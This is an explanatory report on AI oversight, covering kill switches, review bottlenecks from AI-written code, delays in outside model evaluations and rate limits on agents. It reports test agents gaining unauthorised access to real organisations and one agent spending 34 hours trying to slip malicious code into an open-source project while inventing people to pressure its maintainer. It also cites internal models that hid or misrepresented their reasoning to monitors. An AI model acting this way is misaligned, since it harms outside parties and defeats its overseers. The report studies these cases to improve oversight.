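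In ten runs, agents acted against real people and organisations, which was not part of the test. These included nine of the 43 runs that used Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press the maintainer to accept it. The agent spent 34 hours on this, according to The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026).

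On the morning of 28 July, AISI's general security monitoring flagged data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. Nobody at AISI was watching the runs live with purpose-built tools. Staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and found the malicious code. They stopped all related tests and cut off internal access to the most capable models. Within an hour of the alert, they had ended every run and isolated the relevant machines.

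The agents' unsanctioned actions had begun on 25 July. Of the steps in the time test, detection took more than two days, while understanding, deciding and acting together took about an hour, so a faster switch would hardly have helped. AISI also had an easier job than many operators would, because the agents were running on its own machines and none tried to break out of the test environment.

People, not the switch, kept the malicious code out of the project. A member of the public suspected the code and opened it in a secure, isolated environment, and the maintainer refused to accept it. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but acknowledged that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided and that avoiding it depended on human vigilance.

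Ending the runs did not remove what the agents had left on the internet. AISI needed help from GitHub, which hosted the project, to delete it and notify the people the agent had dealt with. One agent had also posted instructions for reusing its accounts and files, which later agents found and used. An operator who stops one agent may therefore still have to stop others from continuing its work.

AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests after the incident. It resumed most of its testing about two months later, after restricting internet access, adding real-time monitoring and changing how it designs tests, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). This is a useful model for a restart rule because AISI announced and made the three changes before resuming the riskiest tests.

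Other agents have gone unnoticed for much longer. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during tests. One happened in January 2026, and Anthropic discovered it only in August. The company's earlier search of about 141,000 test transcripts for such incidents had missed the relevant set.

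### Who should hold the switch?

Trading rules give a kill switch to more than one party. The trading firm has one, the broker that provides its connection can block its orders, and the exchange can cancel them. These controls overlap on purpose, so that someone else can stop the trading if the trader won't or can't.

Responsibility for an AI agent is more scattered, since one company may develop the model, another build an agent with it, and a third use the agent. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt argue in *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) that agents widen the gaps between what these companies know. The company using the agent may be the first to notice strange behavior, while only the developer can tell whether the fault affects every copy of the model. The EU's AI Act doesn't fully settle who should act, and it requires a stop button only for high-risk systems, which many agents are not.

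Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji (2026), in *AI Kill Switches*, consider possible switches at each layer of the technology behind an AI system. They compare these with the emergency systems that shut down processes at refineries and chemical plants when conditions become hazardous. But refinery operators usually know which valves to close and what will happen when they do, while a company that turns off a widely used AI model may have little idea what its customers were using it for. McEachran (2026), in *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*, warns that a shutdown could disrupt everyday work around the world and that organisations need a plan for one.

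How much a kill switch shuts down affects whether anyone will use it. A company can stop one agent on suspicion alone, but would want strong evidence before turning off a model that thousands of businesses depend on. The company using an agent should be able to stop that agent, and the model's developer should be able to stop the model everywhere. Each should give this authority to someone who does not have to answer for the lost revenue.

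Governments might also want a switch in case a developer refuses to use its own. The British government rejected calls for one in September 2026. Hale (2026), in *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences*, quotes the objection that a country with a switch would still be vulnerable to systems built in the United States. Circuit breakers that covered only one exchange had the same problem. However, a national switch could still stop a dangerous system running on computers inside the country.

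## How far has AI work outrun human review?

At Anthropic and Google, AI systems now write most of the new code, and the people who check it can't read much faster than they used to.

### How much of the code is AI-written?

The most detailed figures come from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, which Marina Favaro and Jack Clark wrote for the company's research institute in June 2026. By May, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into the shared code its products and experiments run on. That share was in the low single digits before February 2025, when the company released its first preview of Claude Code. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024.

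Anthropic warns that line counts measure quantity, not quality, and that the eightfold figure is "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain. The 80% figure probably understates Claude's share, because the company can't trace everything Claude wrote and other software generated some of the rest.

Volume matters more to a reviewer than productivity. If Claude writes 300 lines where an engineer would have written 150, the company gains nothing from the extra lines, but anyone checking the code still has to read them.

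Anthropic also polled 130 people on its research teams in March 2026. The median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview, then the company's newest model, as they would have without AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, had little confidence in an earlier survey of the company's staff because of how many people it sampled and how it framed the questions. People also find it hard to judge how much AI speeds them up.

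The share of Google's new code written by AI rose from 50% in autumn 2025 to 75% in April 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026). Engineers approve this code, but their approval doesn't show how carefully they read it. In October, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said the percentage was no longer relevant and that the company now tracks productivity and quality instead (Fraga, *Pichai diz que medir o código escrito por IA já não faz*, 2026).

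OpenAI has published a different measure, which is that its research organisation runs 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day a person works. *OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that this counts running time, not results, so an agent that spends eight hours on a dead end counts as much as one that makes a discovery. The figure is more useful as a measure of how much there is to supervise. On average, each researcher has about three days of agent activity to keep track of for every day of her own work. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that researchers often have several agents running at once.

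### Amdahl's law and the review bottleneck

Anthropic reports that as its staff produced more code, human review became "a new bottleneck". This is what one would expect when only part of a job gets faster. Computer scientists call the principle Amdahl's law, after the computer designer Gene Amdahl:

speedup = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here p is the share of the original working time that gets faster, and s is how many times faster it gets.

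Suppose an engineer spends ten hours on a typical code change, eight writing and testing it and two reviewing it. An AI agent then makes the writing and testing ten times faster. So p is 0.8, s is 10, and the overall speedup is 1 / (0.2 + 0.08), or about 3.6. The change now takes 2.8 hours, two of them spent on review. Even if writing and testing took no time, she would be only five times faster than before.

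In a 40-hour week she used to finish four changes. Now she can finish about 14, if she spends 29 of those hours reviewing. But her manager has heard that the agent is ten times faster and expects 40. That allows one hour for each change. The agent's part takes 48 minutes, which leaves 12 minutes for a review that used to take two hours.

The company can accept 14 changes a week, or it can accept 40 and spend a tenth of the time reviewing each. It could also hire people, but reviewing 40 changes properly would take 112 hours a week, the work of nearly three engineers. Or it could have another AI system do some of the reviewing, as Anthropic has done by having Claude check every proposed change before it merges.

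Some of the extra code at Anthropic has probably had less human attention. If engineers still read every line as slowly as they did in 2024, eight times as much code would take eight times as long to review. That is possible only if review took less than an eighth of their time in 2024, and if it took close to an eighth, they would now have almost no time for anything else. The new code may be easier to read, though, and Anthropic doesn't give figures for time spent on review.

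Some of the extra code may need little review, because Anthropic's staff also use Claude for jobs they would otherwise have skipped, such as building exploratory tools and clearing up old problems. But people also risk losing track of the work that matters. One Anthropic employee wrote that on days when everything breaks, "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore."

### How long a task can an AI system finish?

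AI systems are doing larger pieces of work, as well as more of them. METR tracks the size of the work with the time horizon, a measure that *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task it has a 50% chance of completing, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person.

To calculate an AI agent's time horizon, METR pays software engineers and other specialists to do a set of tasks and records their times. It then runs the agent on the same tasks, fits a curve to the agent's success rate as the tasks get longer, and finds the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* cautions that a two-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take people, not how long the agent works. Agents usually finish several times faster. The tasks also need little background knowledge,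 so two hours is what a new employee might take, not someone who knows the project.

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the time horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months, compared with about every seven months before roughly 2024. The horizon was roughly an hour in March 2025, and by November 2026 public models reached up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks.

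If checking work takes a tenth as long as doing it by hand, a 27-hour task needs 2.7 hours of review. Task length that doubles every 3.6 months grows tenfold in a year, so if the trend continued, reviewing one task would take 27 hours by late 2027. Skipping the review would be unsafe, because by definition the agent fails half the time on tasks of that length. Running the agent again would not always help either. When METR tested GPT-5 on tasks near its limit, the model failed about a third of them on every attempt.

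### Why capabilities are getting harder to measure

METR's old tasks became too easy. In March 2026, it had about 230 of them, none longer than 30 hours, and its estimates were often uncertain by a factor of two in either direction (METR, 2026). By May, it was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The November update added longer tasks, but these take a lot of work to make because someone has to spend days doing each one to find out how long it takes.

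Outside checks suggest that the trend in AI time horizons is more reliable than any single estimate. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% under every variation of the analysis, but that a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3. The scale is also uneven. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that going from three-minute to 30-minute tasks is much easier for AI systems than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

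Much research, unlike METR's standard tasks, has no answer that a computer can check. METR therefore asked models to design new tests of AI systems and had its own staff judge the results. The staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). METR now rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. But grading such work takes expert judgement, so METR has a review bottleneck of its own.

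AI systems may be able to complete much longer tasks in tests than in real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares projections based on METR's time horizons with data on work inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the projected tasks were 33 times as long as those OpenAI's systems could do in practice, and 41 times as long as those Google's could do. Real tasks are messier, and people disagree about how to interpret the difference. It is bad for oversight in one respect, because AI systems are improving fastest at work that a computer can check, which leaves people with the work that is hardest to judge.

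### Do compute and human judgement still set the pace?

Writing code is only one part of AI research, and sceptics argue that other parts still determine how fast the research goes. Researchers need computing power to run experiments, and someone has to decide which experiments are worth running.

The best evidence on overall speed comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent 11 weeks examining the company's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the central estimate at 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Including other developers' models lowered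 the central estimate to 1.4.

Eight times as much code accompanied roughly twice the progress. The two figures cover different periods, but the sceptics are right that the amount of code is a poor guide to the speed of research.

METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration, and emphasised how uncertain this was. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) puts AI's share below half. It models progress as proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45, so doubling labour alone makes progress about 46% faster, while doubling both makes it twice as fast. If AI makes researchers more productive, the company has a strong reason to buy more compute for their experiments, and Tadepalli argues that part of the acceleration should be attributed to this compute.

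In *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, Lorica (2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, and saw no obvious bottleneck in the coming year. But training a model and running experiments are different uses of compute, so this doesn't fully answer Tadepalli. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) argues that a doubling of speed rules out the strongest claims that compute would hold research back, but that compute could still become a bottleneck later.

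There is also good evidence that human judgement still matters. OpenAI's agents independently completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours, but failed 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference (running trained models). The company called people "still central" to AI development (Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*).

Anthropic tested Claude models' judgement by asking what they would have done next at 129 moments when one of its researchers had taken a wrong turn. Another copy of Claude judged the answers. In April 2026 the best model's suggestion beat the researcher's choice 64% of the time, up from 51% for the best model in November 2025. But at 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, the models did better only about 20% of the time.

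None of this reduces the reviewers' work much. A shortage of compute slows experiments more than coding. Researchers who have to choose every direction themselves have less time to check what the agents did with the last one. An agent that fails more than half its tasks also needs more checking than one that rarely fails. But slower progress would lengthen the time between models, which would help outsiders examine the latest one.

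### Reviews that arrive late

METR evaluated GPT-5 in the summer of 2025, before OpenAI released it. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) called this a big step forward, but warned that the approach would need considerable work as models rapidly became more capable. In 2026, METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports came out after Anthropic had finished the reports.

| Subject of METR's review | Date of Anthropic's report | Date of METR's review |
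|---|---|---|
| Risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 | 11 February 2026 | 12 March 2026 |
| Risks from automated AI research | February 2026 | 8 May 2026 |
| The same risks, for models as of 15 July | August 2026 | 5 November 2026 |

The first of these, by METR (2026), took 29 days. The last came 113 days after the date it assessed, but it was a much larger job because it was part of the 11-week investigation at Anthropic, and a longer review may well be a better one. These dates cover only outside review, and the developers' own testing may have become shorter or longer.

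But models now improve more during a 113-day delay than they used to. When time horizons doubled every seven months, they grew by about 44% in that time. At the current pace, they more than double. By the time METR published its review, Anthropic had issued a system card (a developer's description of a model and its tests) for the newer Claude Opus 5.5.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The public learned this almost four months later.

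Anthropic was also more definite in the public version of its report than in the private one. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2", and added in the private version that the speedup might plausibly have exceeded that factor. Outsiders therefore lacked usable evidence as well as time.

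Even a routine time-horizon evaluation typically takes METR at least one or two weeks, although its approximately 1,000 runs could in theory finish in a day. It takes longer because staff have to fix broken tasks and several people check the runs in which the model may have cheated. In mid-2026, METR listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 among the recent models for which it had not published a time horizon.

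### Using a model before outsiders have seen it

Developers can use a new model internally long before they release it. Anthropic's research staff were using Mythos Preview by March 2026, when the company polled them about it. METR published its first time horizon estimate for the model on 8 May. METR may have had access earlier, but a review that begins when a model is ready for customers will always be late for automated AI research, because that research happens inside the company.

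*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reported in November 2026 that both companies had internal models far more powerful than their public ones. More than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates described to Axios models that were difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests, and that sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading version of it for the people monitoring them. Many employees no longer believed the companies could release these models safely, and some wanted to reserve future ones for internal use.

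The sources were anonymous, and they disagreed about whether the problem could be fixed. OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. An Anthropic spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". This is surely right, because holding a model back prevents the public from misusing it but doesn't stop the company's own agents from doing damage. Unreleased models were responsible for the attack on Hugging Face. Release is also the usual occasion for outside testing, so if an unreleased model keeps working on its successor, an internal-only policy removes that occasion for the models that most need testing.

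Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the acceleration in Anthropic's progress becomes clear only when its internal models are included. Someone who looked only at the public models could conclude that, apart from one jump, the company's progress had not sped up.

METR saw more of this evidence than most outsiders have, but it did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's unreleased models. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. That reason is legitimate, but the redactions leave everyone else relying on METR's judgement.

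### Who measures the oversight gap?

Chan and colleagues propose measures that would show whether oversight is keeping up. The table lists those most relevant to human review, with the closest public information on each.

| Measure | What it could reveal | What is public |
|---|---|---|
| AI use in high-stakes decisions | Whether people still make the decisions that matter most | Apparently no regular figures |
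| How researchers spend their time | Whether anyone has time to review | OpenAI published figures in November 2026 |
| Retrospective checks on oversight | How many errors reviewers missed | Apparently no regular figures |
| Incidents of AI subversion | How often AI systems undermine their developers' controls | Accounts of some incidents, but no full count |
| Lists of AI permissions | What agents may do without asking | Apparently no regular figures for AI research |
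| Staff surveys | How much faster people think they work | Summaries from Anthropic and OpenAI |

Chan and colleagues think it would be easiest for companies to start with the time figures, the permission lists and the record of high-stakes decisions. Some of this information is commercially sensitive, so they suggest that governments collect it confidentially and perhaps publish industry-wide totals.

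OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the November instalment of its series, covers researchers' time, their use of agents, the code they change and the experiments they run. Anthropic has disclosed less. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that Anthropic's February report relied on unpublished internal research tests and unpublished monitoring for signs of acceleration, and only summarized its staff survey.

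Time is also becoming harder to record. METR's *February 2026 Progress Report* (2026) discusses new data on how AI speeds up software developers, who increasingly run several agents at once. If an engineer spends an hour reading one agent's code while four others are working, a timesheet may show the hour of review but not the four hours of new work the other agents produced in that time.

Most published figures count what AI systems do, and very few measure how well people check it. Retrospective checks would measure this most directly, though Chan and colleagues expect them to take the most effort. A company could have experienced engineers recheck, without a deadline, 200 changes that its reviewers approved last year and 200 approved this year, and count the serious faults. Suppose they found four in last year's sample and 12 in this year's. If the changes were of similar difficulty and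 the engineers searched equally hard, the company would have good reason to think that its reviewers had taken on more than they could properly check.

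## Can rate limits keep work within what reviewers can handle?

Rate limits can stop work from arriving faster than reviewers can check it. But companies mostly use them to protect computers from overload or to share a service fairly, and a limit low enough for those purposes can be thousands of times too high for a reviewer.

### How a token bucket works

Software engineers often enforce rate limits with a method called the token bucket. The system keeps a count of tokens and adds new ones at a steady rate, up to a fixed maximum. Each action uses up a token, and when none are left, the system refuses further actions or makes them wait.

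Suppose the online shop's bucket holds 10 tokens and gains 20 an hour, and the pricing program spends one on each price change. After a quiet night the bucket is full, so the program can make 10 changes at once. After that it gets one change every three minutes. The most it can do in any period is

bucket size + refill rate × time,

which comes to 30 changes in the first hour and 170 in an eight-hour day. The clerk can properly check 200 a day, so she can keep up.

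A simpler rule would allow 200 changes a day and reset the count at midnight. The program could then make 200 changes just before midnight and 200 just after. A token bucket prevents this only if the bucket is small, because one that held 200 tokens would also allow 200 changes at once. The shop therefore has to choose both a refill rate, which determines the clerk's workload, and a bucket size, which determines how much the program can do before she can react.

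### Order throttles

Exchanges limit how fast trading firms can send them messages, a practice called throttling. CME Group, which runs the E-mini market, describes its throttle in *Messaging Controls*. CME measures the message rate on each of a firm's connections over three seconds. If new orders and similar messages exceed 500 a second, it rejects any more until the rate falls. Above 750 a second, it ends the connection. The limits for cancellations are twice as high, which is sensible because a firm in trouble needs to withdraw its orders.

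At 500 orders a second, a firm could send 1.8 million an hour, far more than anyone could review. The throttle is meant to stop a faulty program from slowing the market for everyone else. It might not catch even a fault as large as Knight Capital's. Knight sent more than 4 million orders in 45 minutes, or about 1,500 a second. Split evenly across three connections, those orders would have stayed just under 500 a second on each.

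European Commission rules require exchanges to limit the number of orders per second from each member, and to decide beforehand what to do when a member reaches the limit. Exchanges must publish these policies but can keep the limit secret, which makes it harder for a member to stay just below it on purpose.

### Delays and batch auctions

The American stock exchange IEX slows trading differently, by sending incoming orders through 38 miles of coiled cable, which delays them by 350 microseconds (0.00035 seconds). Some orders on IEX automatically follow the best price on other exchanges. When that price changes, the delay gives IEX time to update these orders before a faster trader can take advantage of the old price.

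IEX's 350-microsecond delay helps its computers but is far too short to help a person. Knight lost an average of about $60 in that amount of time. A delay also doesn't reduce the number of orders, since they all still arrive slightly later.

*The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (2015), by Budish, Cramton and Shim, proposed a more fundamental change. Exchanges normally process orders one at a time in the order they arrive, so whoever reacts first to news gets the best trades. The paper examined E-minis and a fund that follows the same index, whose prices should move together. When one price moved before the other, a fast trader could profit from the gap. As traders spent heavily on speed, the median duration of these gaps fell from 97 milliseconds in 2005 to 7 in 2011, but the typical profit from each one hardly changed.

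The economists proposed that exchanges collect orders for a short interval, such as a tenth of a second, and then match them all at a single price. A trader who is one millisecond faster than her rivals would benefit only if news arrived in the last millisecond of the interval, or about 1% of the time. The rest of the time, traders would have to compete by offering better prices.

Investors would have to wait for each auction without knowing the price they would get, though a delay of a tenth of a second would matter little to most of them. A more serious problem is that if only one exchange adopted batches, it might lose business to exchanges that kept trading continuously, much as orders move to other exchanges when one halts trading.

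The proposal was meant to end a wasteful race, not to help people supervise trading, and a tenth of a second is still too short for a person to review trades. A software company could use much longer batches, for example by releasing its agents' changes once a day. Reviewers could then look at related changes together and would know when to expect them, but the total amount of work would stay the same.

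### Why reviewers need slack

A limit meant to protect oversight should depend on how much reviewers can check, and it should be somewhat lower than that. Suppose a team can review 40 changes a day. A standard formula from the mathematics of queues gives the average time from a change's arrival to the end of its review:

average time = 1 / (capacity − arrivals)

With 36 arrivals a day, this is 1 / (40 − 36), or a quarter of a working day. With 39, it is a full day.

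| Changes arriving per day | Average time to finish review | Average number unfinished |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 20 | 0.05 days | 1 |
| 30 | 0.1 days | 3 |
| 36 | 0.25 days | 9 |
| 39 | 1 day | 39 |
| 40 or more | No stable average | Keeps growing |

Going from 36 to 39 arrivals a day adds 8% to the work but quadruples the average time. Work arrives unevenly, so a team needs spare time to catch up after a busy day, and at 39 arrivals a day it has very little. At 44 arrivals, the backlog grows by about four changes a day, so after 20 working days it reaches about 80, or two full days of work.

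The formula assumes that changes arrive independently and at random, at a steady average rate. It also assumes that review times vary randomly, following an exponential distribution, that the team works like a single reviewer who takes changes in order, and that no change leaves the queue unreviewed. If every review took equally long, the average at 39 arrivals would be only about half a day. If agents submitted their work in bursts, it would be longer.

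The formula also assumes that reviewers stay equally careful however long the queue gets, which is doubtful. *Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) cites research on patent examiners whose promotions left them less time for each application. They searched less and granted more patents, and those patents were less likely to be valid. A short queue may mean that the limit is working, or that reviewers have started to skim.

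The limit also has to change when capacity does. If one of the team's four reviewers goes on holiday, the team can review only 30 changes a day, and a limit of 36 adds six a day to the backlog. The company could avoid this by issuing a token whenever a reviewer finishes reviewing a change, instead of at fixed times. If it started with nine tokens, agents could never have more than nine unreviewed changes, however slow the reviewers were. Reviewers under pressure might still approve changes quickly to free up tokens, so somebody should recheck a sample of their work.

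### What should the limit count?

The number of changes is a poor measure of how long they take to review. Naito describes the reviewers' load as the number of items multiplied by the time each one needs, and argues that this must stay within the time reviewers have. If a company limits only the number, people have a reason to put more into each item. An agent limited to three changes a day can combine ten small ones into one large one, which may be harder to check than the ten would be separately.

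Naito compares three policies in a simulation in which the time needed per item grows by 10% to 40% a year. When institutions only added reviewers, the load exceeded capacity after a median of five years. Adding a limit on the number of submissions did not change that median. Also charging for long or complicated submissions raised it to eight years. But when the time per item did not grow, the limit on submissions alone kept the load within capacity for all 30 simulated years.

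These results depend on Naito's assumptions, and nobody has measured how fast the time per item is growing. The benefit of the charge mostly disappears if people learn to get around it within about six years. Still, the simulation gives companies a good reason to track how long reviews take as well as how many they finish. Token buckets can account for size, for example by charging one token per 100 lines of code, though ten lines that handle payments may need more attention than 1,000 lines of documentation.

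Naito's simplest safeguard is to cap the reviewers' own hours, for instance at 100 a week, and carry unfinished work over to the next week. Reviewers then never have to hurry, even if someone badly underestimated how long an item takes. The backlog can still grow without limit if too much work keeps arriving, but everyone can see it.

Hiring more reviewers also helps, but not for long if the work keeps growing by a fixed percentage. Naito calculates that if the work grows 30% a year, doubling review capacity once delays the overload by 2.6 years.

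### Limits that rise with the workload

The selling program in the Flash Crash had a rate limit set as a share of recent trading volume, so it could sell faster as its own sales raised that volume.

A software company could make the same mistake. Suppose people merge 20 changes a day, and the company lets agents add new features up to half the previous day's total of merged changes. If that total was 40, the agents can add 20 features on the first day. Other agents then make two repairs for each feature, and these count towards the total. With the people's 20 changes, the total is 80, so the limit on the second day is 40 features. If the agents reach it, the total rises to 140, and the limit on the third day is 70. The limit has more than tripled in two days, while the reviewers can still check only 40 changes a day.

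A company could keep agents from raising their own rate limit by setting a fixed number, or by basing the limit on something agents can't increase, such as the hours reviewers have available. If the limit is instead twice last year's work, the work can keep doubling every year whether or not anyone has checked it.

### Staged release and the CrowdStrike outage

A company can also limit how many people a change reaches in a given time. In a staged release, it sends an update to a small group of users first, watches for problems, and then sends it to larger groups. If the update is faulty, the number of people it harms in the first hour depends mainly on the size of the first group.

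CrowdStrike, a cybersecurity company, skipped these stages for an update to its Windows software on 19 July 2024. The update required the program to read 21 pieces of data, but the program supplied only 20, and trying to read the missing one crashed Windows. According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), the company's tests missed the fault because they accepted any value for the 21st piece, so the program never tried to read it during testing.

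CrowdStrike released the update at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it at 05:27, 78 minutes later, according to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024). By then it had crashed about 8.5 million computers, an average of about 109,000 a minute. TechTarget's *CrowdStrike* reports that this was less than 1% of all Windows devices, but it disrupted hospitals and airlines. Withdrawing the update didn't repair many of the computers, because they kept crashing and restarting.

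If CrowdStrike had first sent the update to 10,000 computers and waited half an hour, it would probably have noticed the crashes, because crashed computers stop reporting back. The outage would then have been about 850 times smaller.

CrowdStrike already released new versions of its software in stages, first to its own staff, then to early adopters, and then to everyone else. It treated this update differently because it was a small settings file, a type meant for responding quickly to new attacks. Four earlier updates of the same type had worked. After the outage, the company began releasing these files in stages too, with time between stages to collect data on how computers were running.

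Staged release leaves customers in the last group exposed to a new attack for longer. It also works only for faults that appear quickly and that someone is watching for. An update that quietly leaked data would be harder to notice than one that caused crashes, and could pass through every stage, just as the AI Security Institute's agents acted against real targets for more than two days before an alarm went off. For AI agents, the wait between stages should therefore depend on how long earlier faults took to discover, which may be days.

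### arXiv's limit of two papers a month

arXiv, a website where researchers share papers before peer review, recently introduced a strict rate limit because of AI. Volunteer moderators check the submissions, which had doubled in two years to 40,363 in September 2026. That month's submissions also led to almost 9,000 support requests, according to Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*. Since 1 October, each person may submit only two papers a month. arXiv called the limit a "stopgap" while it improved its moderation.

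Submissions to arXiv rose despite its author cap, reaching a record 42,152 in October, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026).

A limit on each person's submissions doesn't cap the total, which can keep rising as AI helps more people write papers. At two papers each, 21,076 people could submit 42,152. The limit also applies only to the person who submits a paper, not to the co-authors, so the astronomy blogger telescoper (2026) expected large collaborations to get around it by taking turns. Rejected papers do count towards the limit, as theHigherGeometer (2026) notes, so people can't submit extra papers to make up for rejections.

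One month is too short to test the limit, and October's total might have been even higher without it. The limit was also meant to make moderation fairer. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, said that a fairly small share of authors took up a disproportionate amount of moderators' time with low-quality papers, which could delay good papers by days or weeks (Gault, 2026). If those authors now submit less, the limit may have helped everyone else even though the total rose.

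To control the total, arXiv would have to decide how many papers its moderators can check and make the rest wait. If submissions keep growing faster than moderators' time, arXiv would have to accept a shrinking share or let the queue grow.

arXiv also tries to discourage careless submissions. Authors risk a year's suspension if a paper contains unchecked AI output, such as references to papers that don't exist, according to CERN Courier (2026). This could reduce the number of bad papers, but moderators have to find the evidence first, which takes up some of the time the policy is meant to save.

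### Can people split their work across accounts?

A person can double her allowance by opening a second account unless someone checks her identity. Since January 2026, new authors on arXiv have needed an endorsement from an existing author, which makes extra accounts harder to get. Naito argues that identity checks and limits are of little use without each other, because people can evade a limit with extra accounts, and identity checks alone do not reduce the number of submissions.

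Naito also describes a scheme that would allow submissions above the limit if the submitter waited several hours for each one in an office that checks identities. A company could pay people to wait, so this would mostly deter submissions of low value. If a submission were worth $10,000 and a person's time cost $30 an hour, the wait would have to last more than 333 hours to make the submission unprofitable. Naito does not recommend the scheme, which would be especially hard on disabled people and those who live far from an office.

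The problem is worse with AI agents, because a company can start another copy of an agent in moments. If each agent may take 20 actions a day, a hundred agents can take 2,000. A limit on each agent therefore does little to keep reviewers from being overloaded unless the company also limits the total number of actions.

With only a total limit, one busy team can use up the whole allowance. Suppose 12 engineers share reviewers who can handle 36 changes a day. The company could give each engineer three changes and let them use any their colleagues don't need. Internet providers share out network capacity in much the same way.

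### Limits on AI agents

AI developers already limit how much customers can use their services. Anthropic's *Rate limits* explains that the company enforces its limits with token buckets and applies them to each customer organisation as a whole. Most customers also have a monthly spending cap of between $500 and $200,000, depending on their tier, though those with special arrangements have none. Customers who reach their cap lose access until the next month unless Anthropic agrees to raise the cap.

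Anthropic designed these limits to prevent abuse and accidental overspending and to share its computers fairly, so they are much too high to protect reviewers from overload. For example, a customer can make 300 requests a minute to set up agents or start sessions with them, which is 432,000 a day. Customers can also move to higher limits automatically as they use the service more, so a company that relied on these limits for oversight would find them rising along with its workload.

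Such a company needs lower limits of its own. The table shows four it could use and how an agent could do harm while staying within each.

| Limit on | What it helps with | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Actions per hour | Runaway programs that repeat themselves | One command that deletes thousands of files |
| Spending | Wasted money and excessive computing | Harmful actions that cost almost nothing, such as an email |
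| Copies running at once | Agents that start more agents | A few copies that work very fast |
| Merged changes per day | The reviewers' workload | Very large changes, and harm an agent does before merging anything |

Of these, the limit on merged changes is best at keeping work within review capacity. Agents can still write any number of drafts, but people have to choose which ones to review. The other three are better at limiting damage while an agent is working. They should be enforced outside the agent, at the gateway it uses to reach other systems, so that the agent can't raise its own limits.

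### Slower work and single disasters

Most of what agents produce is fine, so most of the work a rate limit delays will be fine too. But if reviewers can check only 40 changes a day, the 41st has to wait, and a company that drops the limit to get it sooner gets it without a proper check.

Rate limits are worthwhile for some work. A company could let agents change internal notes freely and save its reviewers for code that handles payments or customers' data. If 70 of 100 daily changes were low-risk, the other 30 would be within the 40 that reviewers can handle. But the company would then depend on sorting changes correctly, and people in a hurry would be tempted to call their own work low-risk. Urgent work also needs its own route, because a security fix shouldn't wait behind 30 new features. CrowdStrike's failure came through its fast route, so a fast route should still, at the least, release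 changes to a small group first.

Rate limits alone don't prevent a single disastrous action. An agent limited to deleting one database a day can still delete a critical one. Financial regulators therefore also limit the size of each order. *Resilience of Trading Systems*, the British version of the European rules for trading firms, requires firms to block orders of unusually large value or volume, as well as excessive numbers of messages. Limits on single orders are not enough either, because many smaller orders can add up, as Citigroup's mistaken basket showed.

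Limiting both the size and the rate of an agent's actions caps the damage it can do in a given time. If an agent can make at most four payments an hour, each of up to $500, it can't lose more than $2,000 an hour through payments. Its manager can then judge whether she would notice a problem before the losses became serious.

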